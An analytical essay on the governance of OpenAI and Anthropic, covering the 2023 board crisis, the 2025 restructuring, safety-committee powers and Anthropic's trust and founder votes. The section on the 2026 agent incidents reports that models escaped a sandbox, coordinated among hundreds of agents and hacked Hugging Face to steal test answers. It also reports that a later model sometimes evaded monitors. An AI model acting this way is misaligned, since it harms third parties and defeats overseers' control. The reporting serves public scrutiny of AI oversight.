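After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was at the meeting, recalled in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that she put it even more directly. The staff letter repeated the remark as evidence that the board was unfit to oversee the company.

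Toner told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had warned her that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once, because Altman's dismissal might bring OpenAI down. According to Fortune, she maintained that even the company's collapse might "align with the mission", but she also said that the directors had dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI.

Toner was right in principle. The directors owed their loyalty to a charitable purpose, and the company was only a means to it. OpenAI's own charter allows for the possibility that somebody else will fulfil the mission. If a charity's company were about to do serious harm, its directors might have to close it. The lawyer's argument would also protect any chief executive with enough loyal staff from dismissal, because they could threaten to wreck the company and the directors would then have a legal duty to give in.

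The executives had the better argument about what would happen if OpenAI collapsed. Most of its researchers would probably take their knowledge to Microsoft, which already supplied the computing power and whose board answered to shareholders. Altman would still lead them, but no charity would oversee him. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, made a similar point in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023). She thought the board might have made the right call, but had perhaps put the mission at risk by giving up control over the direction of AI.

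The disagreement depends on what would have replaced OpenAI. If its collapse had slowed a dangerous race or moved its researchers to a more careful organisation, Toner's answer could have been correct in practice as well. If the same people had only moved to Microsoft, the public would have lost a safeguard and gained little beyond whatever delay the move caused. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that for him the answer in November 2023 was "definitely 'No'".

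The directors could reply that collapse was not certain, because some of the signatories were bluffing. Shear might have kept enough of them to rebuild. But the directors would have been risking the charity's control of a leading AI developer, and they had not told the staff or the public why Altman's return would be worse than taking that risk.

### The talks with Anthropic

Merging with Anthropic was one way to keep OpenAI's work under people with a safety mission. Sutskever testified that, on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. They then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify, and the talks ended quickly.

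Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about the idea of a merger, but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Toner publicly denied this after the transcript came out. According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she had not arranged the call and that she disagreed with his recollection that the others supported a merger.

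The two accounts conflict less about who initiated the call than some reports suggest, because Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The accounts differ more clearly on how the other directors felt. Sutskever was under oath, but he was describing other people's attitudes two years later and admitted that he did not definitely remember anyone advocating the merger. Toner knew her own attitude firsthand, though she also had a reason to distance herself from an unpopular idea. This exchange does not include D'Angelo's or McCauley's version, so the question remains open.

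OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would be willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, so the directors did not betray it merely by talking to Anthropic. But a merger would have put a competitor in charge of staff who were already in revolt. The talks also suggest that the directors had no firm plan for running OpenAI without Altman. In three days they appointed Murati, considered handing the leadership to Anthropic and then hired Shear.

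### Could the directors have won?

Several governance experts blamed poor execution. They told MacLellan that the board was too small and inexperienced, that it had left out its own chairman and its major investors, and that a Friday afternoon announcement gave employees no time to absorb the news. Nadella later called the board's handling "amateur city", according to GeekWire, though he had backed the other side.

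Some of this advice would have been hard to follow. Brockman was Altman's closest ally on the board, and Microsoft was his most powerful supporter outside it, so warning either of them might have ended the attempt before the vote. Waiting for the share sale to close in December would have removed one immediate reason to revolt, but the sale covered only a little over 1% of the company's value, so employees would still have had a great deal of money at stake in OpenAI. Waiting would also have given Altman more time to discover the plan or remove Toner.

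Once the dismissal was public, the directors no longer needed to hide their plans from Altman, so secrecy was not a good reason to withhold every example of his alleged dishonesty. They could have described a few incidents from their own experience without exposing any executive. That might not have persuaded employees who cared mainly about their shares, but those who were angry about the silence might have hesitated to sign.

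The board's lack of allies among the managers did even more damage. According to Toner's testimony, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, but Toner thought Murati was the one who could do that. Each side was waiting for the other to justify the dismissal to the staff. If Murati had told them that she shared some of the directors' concerns, the letter might have attracted far fewer signatures. But she wanted Altman to stay, and the directors had apparently not found that out before the vote.

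A more pessimistic explanation is that the directors' legal power was never usable. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that restricting shareholders does not protect an AI developer's mission if "superstakeholders", such as employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, can also push the developer toward profit. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) identify a related conflict, which they call "potentially unmanageable". OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want profits, and then let other people decide how much profit to give up.

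Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and the employees had no vote on who ran the company, but together they could take away most of what the board controlled. Even if the board had communicated better, employees would still have held shares and Microsoft would still have had an interest in OpenAI's technology. Any board that dismissed a popular chief executive in those conditions would have faced serious resistance.

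The outside directors were unwilling to accept the consequences of keeping Altman out, but even on the fifth day their legal power let them influence the terms of his return. He could not get his job back at OpenAI without their agreement, so he had to bargain for it. He returned without a board seat, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and the new board commissioned an investigation of the dismissal. Altman also reluctantly accepted Summers, telling Microsoft's executives that it was "bullshit but i want to save this".

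The outside directors might have been able to use their power. Employees' shares and Microsoft's job offer made a revolt likely, but the board's silence and its misjudgement of Murati probably helped to make it almost unanimous. If the board had kept even a third of the staff, it might have been able to hold out and rebuild. Fortune (2026) reports that only three companies have ever given such mission guardians power over investors, so there are few other cases to compare.

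Microsoft also influenced who replaced the departing directors. Nadella testified that he objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. One of the people he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety had been the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

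## What can OpenAI's outside directors do now?

Sam Altman is now the only insider on OpenAI's boards, so the outside directors could dismiss him without an insider's vote. A committee of outside directors can also stop the release of a model, and by May 2026 it had formally asked for delays twice. But nine of the eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, also sit on the company's board. Very little is publicly known about what the outside directors did when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

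### The review of the 2023 dismissal

After Altman returned in November 2023, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two new members of the three-person board, chose the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal and oversaw its work, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The law firm found that the old board had lost trust in Altman, had described its reasons accurately in public and had acted within its powers. It also found that the directors had moved hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected his dismissal to ease problems among the managers, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The lawyers concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

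That conclusion does not show that the board was wrong to dismiss Altman, because a board can be right to dismiss a chief executive even if his conduct does not oblige it to. The summary also leaves open whether Altman's disputed statements to the directors were true. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODAloop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the original quarrel, but they owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back and had little reason to reopen it.

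In May 2024, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had lost their seats, defended Altman's dismissal in The Economist. They argued that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, so governments must regulate them. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They pointed to WilmerHale's finding that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. They also wrote that they had been in almost daily contact with the company for six months and had found Altman forthcoming.

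Both sides could be right, since each was describing its own experience. Altman may have treated directors he had accepted in a negotiation better than directors who distrusted him. But Taylor and Summers, like their predecessors, could not easily know what he had not told them.

Executives had hesitated to bring complaints to the old board. In March 2024 the new board addressed this weakness by setting up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, returned Altman to the board, and elected three more outsiders, two of whom still serve.

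### What the states demanded in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a typical public benefit corporation, with an entirely separate charity for philanthropy, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to leave the charity in control. The Delaware Department of Justice described the beneficiaries the state represents in this case as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

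In October 2025, both states agreed not to oppose a revised plan, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these:

- Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company cannot change its mission or sell itself without the Foundation's written approval.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
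- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and can require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who is.

The Foundation received 26% of the company, but its control does not depend on that percentage. It comes from a special class of shares that carries the right to appoint directors. This matters because new investors dilute the Foundation's stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the company issued new shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's portion fell to

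26% × (852 − 122) / 852 ≈ 22.3%,

which would be worth about $190 billion. Its power over the board would be the same as before.

That power has two possible gaps. The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" right to appoint directors but does not make its right to remove them exclusive, so somebody else might be able to remove a director, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement. The more serious gap is that the Foundation's board can give up its special shares. Under ordinary majority voting, six of its eleven directors could do so, and nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, which would give the state some time to go to court.

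### Who sits on the two boards

The table lists the directors as of December 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) compiled the business ties in its review of OpenAI's compliance with the agreements, shortly before Paul Christiano joined.

| Director | Boards | Background | Business ties in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (insider) | Both | OpenAI's chief executive | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
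| Bret Taylor (chair of both) | Both | Former Salesforce executive | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's Poe is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | Infrastructure investor | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Both | Founder of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | Nubank is a customer |
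| Robin Vince | Both | Chief executive of BNY, an American bank | BNY is a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Both | Former head of the US National Security Agency | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Both | Former general counsel of Sony | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | None listed |
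| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | AI safety researcher | Joined after the review |

Any five of the eight outsiders on the company's board could dismiss Altman. In the autumn of 2023, dismissing him took the votes of all three outsiders and Sutskever. The directors lost the dispute that followed when staff revolted, so a larger majority would not by itself protect today's directors from another revolt.

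Whether most of OpenAI's directors are independent depends on how strict the definition is. To meet the states' condition, at least five of the nine must be independent. Only three have no business tie on the list, so the board must count at least two of the other outsiders as independent. That may be reasonable in some cases. For example, a bank that buys OpenAI's services would probably gain from better models, but it would also suffer if those models made hacking easier.

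Vélez and Vince joined both boards on 21 July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted their appointment as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, according to a Chinese-language profile by 康 (2026), *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理*, so he has some experience of saying no to profitable ideas. But neither banker specializes in AI safety. Kolter and Christiano are the only AI researchers among the outsiders, and neither has a vote on the company's board.

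An outside director who receives OpenAI shares is no longer financially disinterested. Before the restructuring, OpenAI stated that its independent directors held no equity in it. California's memorandum does not bar directors from holding shares or being paid in them, and it does not limit their pay. Companies about to list on a stock exchange often pay outside directors partly in shares. American charities must report their directors' pay in their tax returns, but the return for 2026, the first full year under the new structure, is not due until 2027. If OpenAI sought a listing, its prospectus would also have to disclose what the company pays its directors.

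### From test results to a release

OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough to release under a policy that dates from April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The decision goes through five steps:

1. Staff test the model and report on what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability, for example in cybersecurity.
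3. If it has, staff report on the safeguards, and the group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the decision. He can accept whatever risk remains, and can decide without waiting for the group.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

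Under this policy, outside directors become involved last, after the chief executive has decided. The 2025 agreements strengthen their position by requiring the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can also halt a model even if it meets all the company's own risk thresholds, which is valuable because managers design the tests.

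OpenAI has not published the contract, so it is unclear whether the committee has to approve every release or has to step in to stop one. This could matter because the directors work part-time. If their approval is required, OpenAI has to wait until they have found time to examine a model, but if they have to object, OpenAI can release it whenever they are too busy or do not know that anything is wrong.

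Kolter, who chairs the committee, interprets its job broadly. He told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2025). For instance, the committee could hold back a chatbot that might damage people's mental health.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that it had delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its "final review". He also said that nobody at the company had resisted. There is no public record of the committee stopping a model permanently.

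Kolter testified under oath and described specific actions, so the delays very likely happened. But he didn't identify the models or say how long they were delayed. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for a major sacrifice. A delay of a few days to collect more data does the company little harm. Holding back a major model for six months while competitors released theirs would be a much harder test of the committee's authority.

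### Why Kolter and Christiano only observe the company's board

Kolter cannot join the company's board, because both states required the committee's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. On most subjects, the company's directors have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. They also approve budgets and sales plans that depend on releasing new models. Kolter has no part in those decisions, so if he halts a model, it will not be one he helped to finance.

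A director at such a distance from the company could easily know too little about it. The states therefore gave the chair the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything that the company's directors routinely receive, and anything else they are sent about safety. He therefore has much the same information as they do, but they too depend on what managers choose to report.

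The agreements also gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He sits on the committee with Kolter and, like him, observes the company's board without a vote, according to the OpenAI Foundation. (California's version of the condition refers to a "current" director, which might mean somebody who was already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's version has no such wording, and Christiano clearly satisfies it.)

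Christiano knows the company better than most outsiders could. From 2017 to 2021 he led its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He also helped develop a central method for training chatbots. He later founded a research organisation and evaluated advanced models for the US government. He is still a government adviser, but in that role he will take no part in matters that concern OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. He was once a trustee of Anthropic.

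Christiano is also unusually frank for a new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge AI developers by results they can verify from outside.

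Even so, Kolter and Christiano may not be able to halt a model by themselves. The committee had four members in November 2025. Kolter was then the only director who did not serve on both boards, so the other three members must have served on both. If all three have stayed, Christiano's arrival raised the membership to five, and he and Kolter would need to persuade one of the three who also sit on the company's board.

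### Can shared directors resist the pull of profit?

The nine directors who sit on both boards have to be loyal to both a charity and a company with investors. On safety, the states dealt with this conflict by giving both boards the same duty. The board of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the sales lost by delaying a model against the public's interest, but OpenAI's company board is not allowed to consider shareholders' losses when it makes safety decisions.

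According to Stokel-Walker, the nonprofit scholar Ellen Aprill considers these protections stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly to hand out grants. But she also worries about directors who are "dazzled" by possible profits, and a legal duty cannot control their motives, which can still influence their decisions.

The directors can decide that a question is not about safety. OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security". The term clearly covers releasing a model that could help make weapons, but it is unclear whether it covers a military contract or how soon to restart training after an accident.

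They can also argue that profit serves the mission, for example by paying for safety research. A director could sincerely believe this, and a court would find it very hard to tell that belief from an excuse. The attorneys general can sue OpenAI if it breaks the agreements, but they would have to show what the directors had considered.

The states also require shared directors to take annual training to remind them that their duties are to the mission, not to private interests. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an employee of the company helps teach the directors how to oversee it.

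The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the Foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim was too strong even then, because the charity's board had tried to impose its judgment in 2023, although it failed. Kolter's later testimony about delays is further evidence against it. But nobody outside OpenAI has yet seen the Foundation prevail over the company in a serious dispute.

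The Foundation's lack of staff supports Weissman's side. It hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone working to oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and "not a research organization", and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

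The directors could change this. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore demand several full-time engineers to check safety tests for the committee. But a majority of the board would have to vote for that, and most of its members are also responsible for the company's costs.

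### The agent incidents of 2026

A serious incident tested the new arrangements in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had weakened their tendency to refuse. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown software flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

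About 1,200 agents, copies of the models that were working on separate tasks, had found a way to exchange messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain put together the events that led up to it, mostly from OpenAI's own reports:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents began to communicate on an improvised message board. A team noticed that month, but did not understand its significance |
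| 27 June | Staff connected suspicious activity to the hacking tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after repairing the server |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. There is no public record of whether anyone told the committee about them before the attack. It would not be surprising if nobody did, because the staff who advised against stopping the tests evidently did not think the problem was serious and so had little reason to report it to the directors.

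The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped much either, because one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and could have required stricter isolation during the tests if it had known about the weaknesses.

After the attack, the committee oversaw OpenAI's investigation, and the company briefed it regularly on new restrictions in its research systems. OpenAI also promised to review the results with the committee and the internal advisory group. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by mid-September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

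OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These steps delayed its work and cost it money, but the announcement presented them as the company's own decisions and did not mention the committee. The directors may have insisted on the steps or only heard about them afterwards.

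The committee faced a difficult decision over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for its hacking ability. OpenAI had promised in its *Preparedness Framework* to update the document before any model reached that level, because it did not yet specify safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had given Astra the rating without making the update. The committee could have halted the release, so it either approved it or let it go ahead.

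There were reasons to do so. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra respected security limits better than its predecessor, and monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation of internal work. But its written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what it was doing, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. A careful director could have voted either way, and the public has no account of how the committee weighed these findings.

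OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions the committee only as a body that may oversee the company's decisions. The delay could be the third that the directors requested, or managers could have decided on it alone.

Some staff still see the committee as the place to take their concerns. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote to the committee and two other bodies, saying that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They had an obvious grievance, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals that it could not share. But if they were right about their colleagues, the committee would lose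 one of its few sources of information that does not pass through managers.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the 2025 conditions, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the case goes to trial, the lawyers may ask for the committee's records, as Musk's lawyers obtained testimony about the 2023 board.

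## What can Anthropic's outside directors and its trust do?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the company's seven directors. Together, those four could outvote the other three to oppose the release of a model, and they could probably dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. But one of the trust's directors left in May 2026, and the board still had an empty seat in September. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November, the founders also secured most of the votes on ordinary shareholder questions and some power to interfere with the trust's choices.

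### From the trustees to the chief executive

The trustees own no Anthropic shares and get none of its profits. Anthropic pays them only for their time, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*. They control a single Class T share, which has no economic value and generally no vote on ordinary shareholder questions. It mainly lets them elect and remove the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the board's seats. The full board supervises Amodei.

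The trustees cannot directly dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit noted. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected to dismiss him, or replace those directors with people who would. The trustees also do not run the company or set its strategy, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, although they advise its leaders on decisions about AI's risks. A trustee who thinks a model is dangerous cannot order a director to vote against it, because directors have to use their own judgment. The trustees can only replace the director, perhaps after the model is already in use.

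Unlike most trusts, which benefit particular people, Anthropic's is a "purpose trust" that exists to pursue the company's public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. An early version of the charter gave them five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with at least half of the total votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch. Part-time trustees would have little time to understand a complicated transaction and agree on a response.

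### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and let the trust's power over the board grow in stages. Under the early charter, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the past year, so the trust could have had its full rights by early 2025. But the eight months began only when the board made its determination, so the existing directors had some control over when the trust could choose most of their successors.

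The trust's early appointees to the board included Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board.

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, tried to work out which directors Anthropic was counting. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan made three, and a majority of the seven-member board required a fourth. He first inferred that the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined in February, although Anthropic had not mentioned the trust when it announced his appointment. After another reader's suggestion, Kingston thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder.

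If the fourth director was Liddell, outsiders the trust had chosen could outvote the other directors. If it was Daniela Amodei, the trust's majority depended on a founder who also helps run the company.

Kreps left the board on 22 May, five weeks after the announcement. In late September one of the seven seats was vacant, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*. The trust has the right to fill a majority of the authorised seats, but because one of those seats is empty, it has chosen at most three of the six voting directors.

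Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It wrote seven drafts of its prospectus, and the first gave the founders no special votes, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added them. This may not have been a reaction to the trust's new majority, because founders often secure special votes before a listing, when it is easier. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

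### The trustees and directors

The trust is supposed to have five trustees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four in October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026;
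- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard, who joined in October 2026.

The fifth, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, of whom only Shah remains. Under the trust's original design, sitting trustees elect new ones, although press reports described Anthropic as appointing Bernanke and Stubbs.

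The table shows the six directors who remained after Kreps left.

| Director | Position | Who elected the director |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (insider) | Chief executive | Shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei (insider) | President and chair of the board | Shareholders, or possibly the trust |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | The trust |
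| Vas Narasimhan | Member of the safety and risk committee | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Member of the safety and risk committee | Possibly the trust |

The trustees have to be financially disinterested, but the directors they elect can own Anthropic shares, as Hastings and Narasimhan do. If delaying a model lowered the company's value by 10%, Narasimhan would lose about $1.5 million.

Anthropic's board had no risk committee when researchers compared developers' safety policies in 2025. It has since created one, with Narasimhan and Liddell as its members, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Narasimhan has useful experience, because he runs a company that must prove its drugs are safe before selling them. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, and the reports on the prospectus do not describe a power to halt releases, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. Two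 people with demanding careers elsewhere would also struggle to examine every new model themselves.

Anthropic's audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express. The company used the stock exchange's exemption for controlled companies to give Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, a seat on the nominating and governance committee. Such a committee normally recommends board candidates, so a founder can influence which outsiders the board considers.

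### What the founders keep

The seven founders vote together through Founder LLC, which owns one Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells. The founders can therefore decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of them can usually direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, though some decisions need a higher threshold. Dario Amodei cannot direct it alone. If the founders cannot form a majority, the 50.1% is generally voted in the same proportions as the ordinary shares, so the other shareholders decide. This could happen if one founder left and the remaining six split evenly.

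The founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them, counting some options and stock that they have not yet received. At the listing price, that is a little over 9% of the company. If they voted all of these shares the same way as Founder LLC, their portion of the votes would be about

50.1% + 9.4% × 49.9% ≈ 55%.

This is enough to win any ordinary vote, but not one that requires two thirds of the shareholders.

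Neither the founders nor the trust's directors can sell Anthropic without the other side. A merger ordinarily needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so four trust-elected directors could block one on the board, and the founders could block it as shareholders. The founders' votes therefore also protect the mission from a buyer who wants only profit. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the arrangement could make an unwanted takeover harder.

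The founders' special votes have no fixed end date. They start to expire if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, so at least five would have to leave. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F share without paying for it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust can keep its own share, and ordinary shareholders would then choose the other three directors. This would make the trust much stronger, because no single group of shareholders would have a guaranteed majority.

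Once the founders' share has gone, Anthropic plans to divide the board into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Shareholders at most large American companies now elect every director annually. Under Anthropic's plan, an investor who bought most of its shares would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the board, even if the trust no longer chose any directors. It would also take longer to replace directors who neglected the mission.

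### A dispute over releasing a model

Suppose all seven board seats are full. Dario and Daniela Amodei and the third shareholder-elected director want to release a new model, but the four outsiders elected by the trust think it is too dangerous. The table shows the main actions each side could take and what remains unclear about them.

| Move | Who could make it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the release | Four directors | Whether a release needs the board's approval in the first place |
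| Dismiss the chief executive | Probably four directors | Whether this needs more than a simple majority |
| Replace the three shareholder-elected directors | Founder LLC | Little, if at least four founders agree |
| Replace a trust-elected director | The trustees | How far the founders can interfere with one of the four seats |
| Reduce the trust's powers | The founders and employees together, according to thezvi | Whether the board also has to agree |

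Delaware law does not require the board to vote on a release, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic's board to have the final say on one. The managers might therefore be able to release the model unless the board stopped them. With all seven directors present, the four outsiders could block the release by four votes to three.

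If one of the four seats were empty, the vote would be three to three and the motion to stop the release would fail. But if Anthropic's rules required the board to approve each release, a tie would block the release. The outcome could therefore depend on whether board approval is required, which Anthropic has apparently not made clear in public.

If Amodei refused to accept the board's decision, an ordinary board could dismiss him by a simple majority. But Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that some decisions by Anthropic's board require a supermajority. If dismissing the chief executive were one of them and the threshold were two thirds, the outsiders would need five votes but have only four. Even if they dismissed him, Amodei would remain a director, because the founders' votes control his seat. He might also keep his vote in Founder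 LLC, though Financial Express describes that vote as belonging to "continuing" founders, and a dismissed chief executive might not count as one.

The founders need one more vote, and they could not get it by replacing directors. Their 50.1% does not let them remove the trust's directors, and the other three already support the release. They might persuade one of the four outsiders, but the trustees could then replace that director with somebody who opposed the release. The trustees would have to agree among themselves, and while only four are serving they could split evenly.

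The founders may also have a way to contest one of the trust's seats. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that a board committee under the founders' control can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. Fried said "help", so the committee probably cannot do it alone. The board would be split three to three if the founders kept the seat empty, and they would have a four-to-three majority if they filled it with their own candidate.

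The trust therefore seems to have secure control of only three seats. That is less than a majority, but more than most outside shareholders could hope for at a founder-controlled company.

### Who can change the rules?

The founders might instead try to reduce the trust's powers. The early charter made this very difficult, because a change to the trust's rights needed a large shareholder vote and the support of at least 75% of the directors. On a board of seven, that would have meant six directors, so any two of the trust's four directors could have blocked the change.

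Anthropic revised its charter for the listing, and the new conditions for changing the Class T share are separate from those for the founders' share. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. If that is right, either the old 75% rule no longer applies or the founders and employees can get around it.

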